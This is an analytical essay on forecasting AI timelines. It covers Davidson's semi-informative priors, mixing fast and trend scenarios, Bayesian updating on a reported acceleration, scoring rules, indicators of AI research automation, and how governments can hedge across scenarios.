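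A year of research in 2020 involved far more people and computers than a year in 1960. The central estimate rises to 8% if a trial is instead a fixed percentage increase in total research effort, and to 15% if it is a fixed percentage increase in the computing power used for the largest AI systems. Davidson initially gives each of the three versions a weight of 30% and the remaining 10% to AGI being impossible. His final estimate is about 8% by the end of 2036, and he finds anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

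A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to Davidson's method, calls the method useless because AI research has no clear "first trial". Davidson had anticipated a similar complaint and compared his formula with models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. After the first few decades, the yearly chances from his formula and from those models agreed within a factor of two. The results therefore depend heavily on the choice of 1/300 and less than it seems on the idea of repeated trials.

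The method's biggest weakness is how much evidence it ignores. Six more years without AGI lower the yearly chance only from 1/364 to 1/370, no matter what AI learned to do in those years. In 2021, Davidson thought this omission made his near-term estimates too high, because AI was then so far from AGI. By late 2026, it probably makes them too low. The estimate is a reasonable starting point, but a forecaster then has to account for the rest of the evidence.

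### Mixing models

A forecaster who can't decide between a fast model and a trend model doesn't have to choose. Suppose the fast model gives an event a 90% chance of happening within ten years and the trend model gives it 5%. If the fast model gets a weight of 0.2, the combined forecast is:

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 5% = 22%

Most of the 22% comes from the fast model, which the forecaster thinks is probably wrong. Each extra 0.1 of weight on that model adds 8.5 percentage points to the forecast, while doubling the trend model's 5% adds only four. So working out how likely the fast model is to be right is more useful than arguing about the details of the trend model.

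The mixture can have two humps. The table extends the example with made-up probabilities for later decades:

| Years from now | Fast model | Trend model | Mixture, weight 0.2 | Mixture, weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 90% | 5% | 22% | 47.5% |
| 11–20 | 10% | 5% | 6% | 7.5% |
| 21–30 | 0% | 15% | 12% | 7.5% |
| 31–40 | 0% | 25% | 20% | 12.5% |
| 41–50 | 0% | 25% | 20% | 12.5% |
| 51–60 | 0% | 15% | 12% | 7.5% |
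| Later | 0% | 10% | 8% | 5% |

With a weight of 0.2 on the fast scenario, the median is about 35 years from now, which doesn't show the 22% chance that the event happens in the first ten. With equal weights, the median is about 13 years from now, in a decade when the event is unlikely to happen. The median is also very sensitive to the weight. Raising the weight from 0.4 to 0.6 moves the median from 24 years to nine.

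Forecasters can mix the views of experts in the same way. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that when well-informed people keep disagreeing, anyone who predicts a narrow range of dates must believe that hardly any of the others could be right. He suggests that it would be reasonable to mix the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil for when AI could replace 99% of remote jobs. Their medians were very different, but each gave some probability to a wide range of dates, so the mixture would probably have one early peak and a long tail instead of two peaks.

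A single year is still a bad summary of such a forecast. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually every mental task was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. Divided by American presidential term, his forecast puts 28% on the current term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after and 24% on later terms, so a plan made only for the most likely term would have about a 65% chance of being wrong.

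### Updating on a reported doubling

New evidence should change the weights. Suppose a forecaster gives the fast scenario a 10% chance, and an evaluator then reports that the pace of AI progress at a leading company has doubled. The forecaster thinks such a report had a 50% chance of appearing if the fast scenario is true and a 4% chance if it isn't. All these numbers are illustrative.

Imagine 1,000 possible worlds that match the forecaster's beliefs. The fast scenario is true in 100 of them, and 50 of those produce the report. It is false in the other 900, and 36 of those produce the report. Of the 86 worlds with the report, the fast scenario is true in 50, so its weight rises from 10% to 58%.

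Now suppose there is an even chance that the measure is misleading, in which case it shows such a jump 30% of the time in either scenario:

| | Fast scenario | Trend scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds at the start | 100 | 900 |
| A reliable measure shows a jump | 25 | 18 |
| A misleading measure shows a jump | 15 | 135 |
| All worlds with a jump | 40 | 153 |

The fast scenario is true in 40 of the 193 worlds with a jump, so its weight rises only to 21%. The measure is misleading in 150 of them, so the chance that it is misleading rises from 50% to 78%. A jump should therefore make the forecaster take the fast scenario more seriously and trust the measure less.

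METR's report on Anthropic probably falls somewhere between these two cases. METR warned that its estimate could mislead, but it checked several kinds of internal evidence. Some evidence should hardly change the weights. For example, if employees would report large productivity gains in almost any world, their reports are about as likely in one scenario as in the other. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the staff polls at Anthropic very weak evidence, partly because employees put little effort into their answers.

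A second reading from the same index wouldn't help much if a flaw in the index caused the first jump. A different, reliable measure would help far more. Suppose it had the same chances of jumping as we originally gave the index, 50% if the fast scenario is true and 4% if it isn't. A jump in the new measure would then raise the fast scenario's weight from 21% to 77%, and no jump would lower it to 12%.

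Choosing the 50% and the 4% is the hardest part, because a result can seem obvious once people know it. Forecasts written beforehand are a useful check, but they may not give the probability needed. For example, Kokotajlo's earlier figure of about 4% for the observed acceleration covers all the futures in his model, including the fast ones, so it can't be used without adjustment as the chance of the report under the trend scenario.

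The result also applies only to the milestone being forecast. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists 14 common mistakes, including forecasting what "could" happen instead of what "will". Suppose a forecaster gives a 58% chance that AI becomes able to speed up research several-fold, an 80% chance that companies then use it that way, and a 25% chance that explosive economic growth follows. The chance of explosive growth by this route is then about 12%.

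### The cost of saying "never"

A forecaster who gives the fast scenario a probability of zero can't update this way, because there are no fast worlds to count. A very low starting probability has nearly the same effect. The report that raises 10% to 58% would raise 0.1% to only about 1.2%.

Scoring rules also punish such forecasts. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best average score by reporting the probability they actually believe. The Brier score, which graded Tetlock's forecasters, is one example, and the logarithmic score is another. In the logarithmic version, the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

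| Probability given to the event | Penalty if it happens | Penalty if it doesn't | Average penalty if the true chance is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.61 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 1% | 4.61 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 0.001 | 0.69 |
| 0% | infinite | 0 | infinite |

Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who believes a fast scenario has a 10% chance can expect the lowest average penalty by reporting 10%. Reporting 20% raises the average penalty slightly, while reporting 0.1% raises it by about ten times as much. If the forecaster reports 0% and the scenario happens, the penalty is infinite, and no later success can make up for it. The Brier score is less severe because its penalty can never exceed 1.

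Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology) that scoring rules hardly penalize people who overestimate very rare events. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. It would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would get the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

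In a footnote, they explain that the best answer for a forecaster who is unsure of the risk is the mean. This is more accurate than their conclusion that the forecaster should report the higher end of the range, which exaggerates the incentive. If the true chance is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100, the forecaster should report about 0.5%. This is half the higher figure but fifty times the lower one, so even an honest forecast can look alarming to someone who thinks the lower figure is right.

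This problem is much less serious for a probability near 10%. If a forecaster calls a hundred separate events 10% likely and only one of them happens, the overconfidence will be obvious.

### Indicators named in advance

Forecasters can avoid fitting their explanation to the result by writing down what they expect to see in each scenario before the data arrive. They should also decide in advance what would make them less confident in the fast scenario. In the first version of the example, 914 of the 1,000 worlds produce no report of a doubling, and the fast scenario is true in 50 of those 914. Someone who would raise the weight to 58% after a report must therefore lower it to about 5.5% if a report could have appeared but didn't. People who become more confident after a jump but ignore a year without one will drift towards the fast scenario whatever happens.

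Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for following AI's role in AI research. They include tests, staff surveys, records of how researchers spend their time, and company figures on spending and headcount. Drawing on their list and other measures of AI progress, a forecaster could write down expectations like these:

| Indicator | Fast scenario | Trend scenario |
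|---|---|---|
| Computing power needed for a fixed level of performance | Falls by much more than two-thirds a year | Keeps falling by about two-thirds a year |
| Gain in research productivity per point on the capabilities index | Rises above 15% | Stays near 9% or falls |
| Share of AI research spending that goes on computing power | Rises as companies need fewer researchers | Changes little |
| Share of computing power that runs AI for a company's own research | Rises quickly | Rises slowly |
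| Best public score on the capabilities index | Rises by well over 14 points a year | Rises by about 14 points a year |

The 15% in the second row is Cunningham and colleagues' threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. It is useful because it comes from a theory about what causes acceleration and because they published it with their own estimate of 9%. To improve that estimate, they want AI companies to publish how quickly their software becomes more efficient, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

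No single indicator would be enough. The share of spending that goes to computing power could rise because a company raised a lot of money and bought chips, even if AI did no more of the research. Chan and colleagues warn that test scores can show AI getting closer to automating research without showing how far it has to go. Even a good measure can stop working when people change how they use AI. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR notes that many programmers now run AI agents on several tasks at once, which makes it harder to measure how long each task takes.

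Some indicators give more warning than others. Tests of research skill can show that AI could take over a task before any company lets it. Reviews of mistakes in AI-written code come only after the code is in use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calls such reviews lagging indicators and points out that they don't show when automation has gone too far. Tracking any metric is of limited use if nobody has decided what value should lead to action.

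Companies may have good reasons to keep some of these figures private. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the sensitive figures confidentially and perhaps publish only industry totals. They also suggest that outside groups estimate headcount and computing use from public sources. An industry total could still hide an acceleration at one company, so officials would need to see each company's figures.

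### When 10% is enough

Whether to prepare for the fast scenario depends on both how likely it is and how much preparation would help. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion on preparations that would prevent $20 billion of damage in the fast scenario and do nothing otherwise. The spending is worthwhile on average if the chance of the fast scenario is above 5%, so the government doesn't need to know whether the chance is 10% or 50%. If the preparations cost $8 billion, the threshold would be 40%, and the government would need to know.

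Ord compares a government that ignores a credible early date to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year. Most experts would agree that it probably won't erupt, but the mayor would be irresponsible to carry on as if it couldn't. Ord also thinks uncertainty about AI is unlikely to disappear until the changes are already happening, when only the crudest responses will be possible. For example, if training enough inspectors takes three years, a government that waits until the fast scenario is more likely than not may start too late.

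A scenario's importance doesn't make it more probable, but people often confuse the two when they discuss dates. Ord notes that some people talk about AI transforming the world within a few years because that would matter so much, while others talk about ten or twenty years because they think that is more likely. Two people can disagree in this way while giving the same probabilities. Ord's median date is 2038 for AI that doubles the pace of science and technology and could take over the world if it had the wrong aims. He still gives it about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years.

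### Are the probabilities too unreliable?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They describe three ways a forecaster could justify such a number. The first is to count similar events in the past, but they think nothing in the past is similar enough. The second is to calculate it from a reliable theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts, but nobody has one for AI. The third is personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

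Estimates of the risk vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts gave AI at least a 12% chance of causing extinction by 2100, while the superforecasters' median was 0.38% and a quarter of them gave a figure close to zero. Months of argument changed few minds. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government must be able to justify restrictions to the people they burden, and that a forecaster's good record on elections doesn't justify a guess about extinction. They also warn that if the imagined loss is large enough, even a tiny probability can seem to justify almost anything.

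One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, the two can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and the reader asks why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that giving numbers makes forecasters accountable, because others can check who was right about AI progress. A government also has to judge how likely the fast scenario is, even if nobody writes down a number. In the $1 billion example, doing nothing makes sense only if that chance is below 5%.

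The objection is strongest against using a small, disputed probability of extinction to justify a drastic policy. It is much weaker against forecasts of the pace of AI progress, which people can check within a year or two. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects can be useful for policy if the questions are clear, but they think many aren't. For example, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that AI would match human intelligence before 2040, but the question defined this by performance in exams. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy.

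A broad claim such as "a century in a decade" is harder to check than a forecast of an exam score but easier to check than a forecast of human extinction. Forecasters can check parts of it, but Davidson's range of 1% to 18% shows how much even a careful estimate can depend on judgement. It would be a mistake to choose between two policies because one forecaster says 10% and another says 12%, but a difference between 1% and 50% would matter for many decisions, even if neither number were precise.

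### Plans for both scenarios

Mowshowitz thinks a good plan must work whether AI changes the world in 2027 or much later. A plan that needs ten years of preparation would not be ready if the change came in 2027, and a plan that spends everything by the end of that year, or relies entirely on the politicians and companies that are powerful now, would fail if it came much later.

One way to pass both is to divide the effort. Suppose an organisation can work on either scenario, and each doubling of its spending on one of them brings the same extra benefit there. If the fast scenario has weight *w* and those benefits matter *k* times as much in it, the best share of spending for the fast scenario is:

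share = *wk* / (*wk* + 1 − *w*)

If both scenarios matter equally, a 10% weight on the fast scenario justifies giving it 10% of the spending. If the benefits matter three times as much in the fast scenario, perhaps because people have less time to correct mistakes, the best share is 25%. At the same three-to-one ratio, the best share would be 44% after the doubtful report in the earlier example, which raised the weight to 21%, and 81% after the trustworthy report.

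Ord recommends this kind of hedging to governments, academics and charities, which he thinks do too little to prepare for early dates. He worries that people who already work on AI risk may give them too much weight. Starting a research field, training students or building an organisation can take years but have a large effect if there is time. On Ord's forecast, a book that needs five years to make a difference has about a one-in-five chance of coming too late, so it keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. For someone who gave transformative AI a 60% chance of arriving within five years, the book would keep only 40% of that value, but it might still be worth writing if the next best project was much less useful.

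Some measures are useful in both scenarios. Government staff who can check an AI company's claims would help with an intelligence explosion and with ordinary fraud and security problems. Unemployment insurance that expands automatically when many people lose their jobs would help whether AI or a normal recession caused the losses. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that help across a wide range of risk estimates, but oppose restrictions on AI development.

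A government could also agree now on stricter measures that take effect only if the indicators cross set thresholds. For example, a law could require outside review before a company uses a new model for AI research, but only once two separate indicators have crossed their thresholds. In the trend scenario, the law would add little burden beyond the measurements. But companies would have a reason to keep their reported figures just below the thresholds, so someone independent would have to take the measurements.
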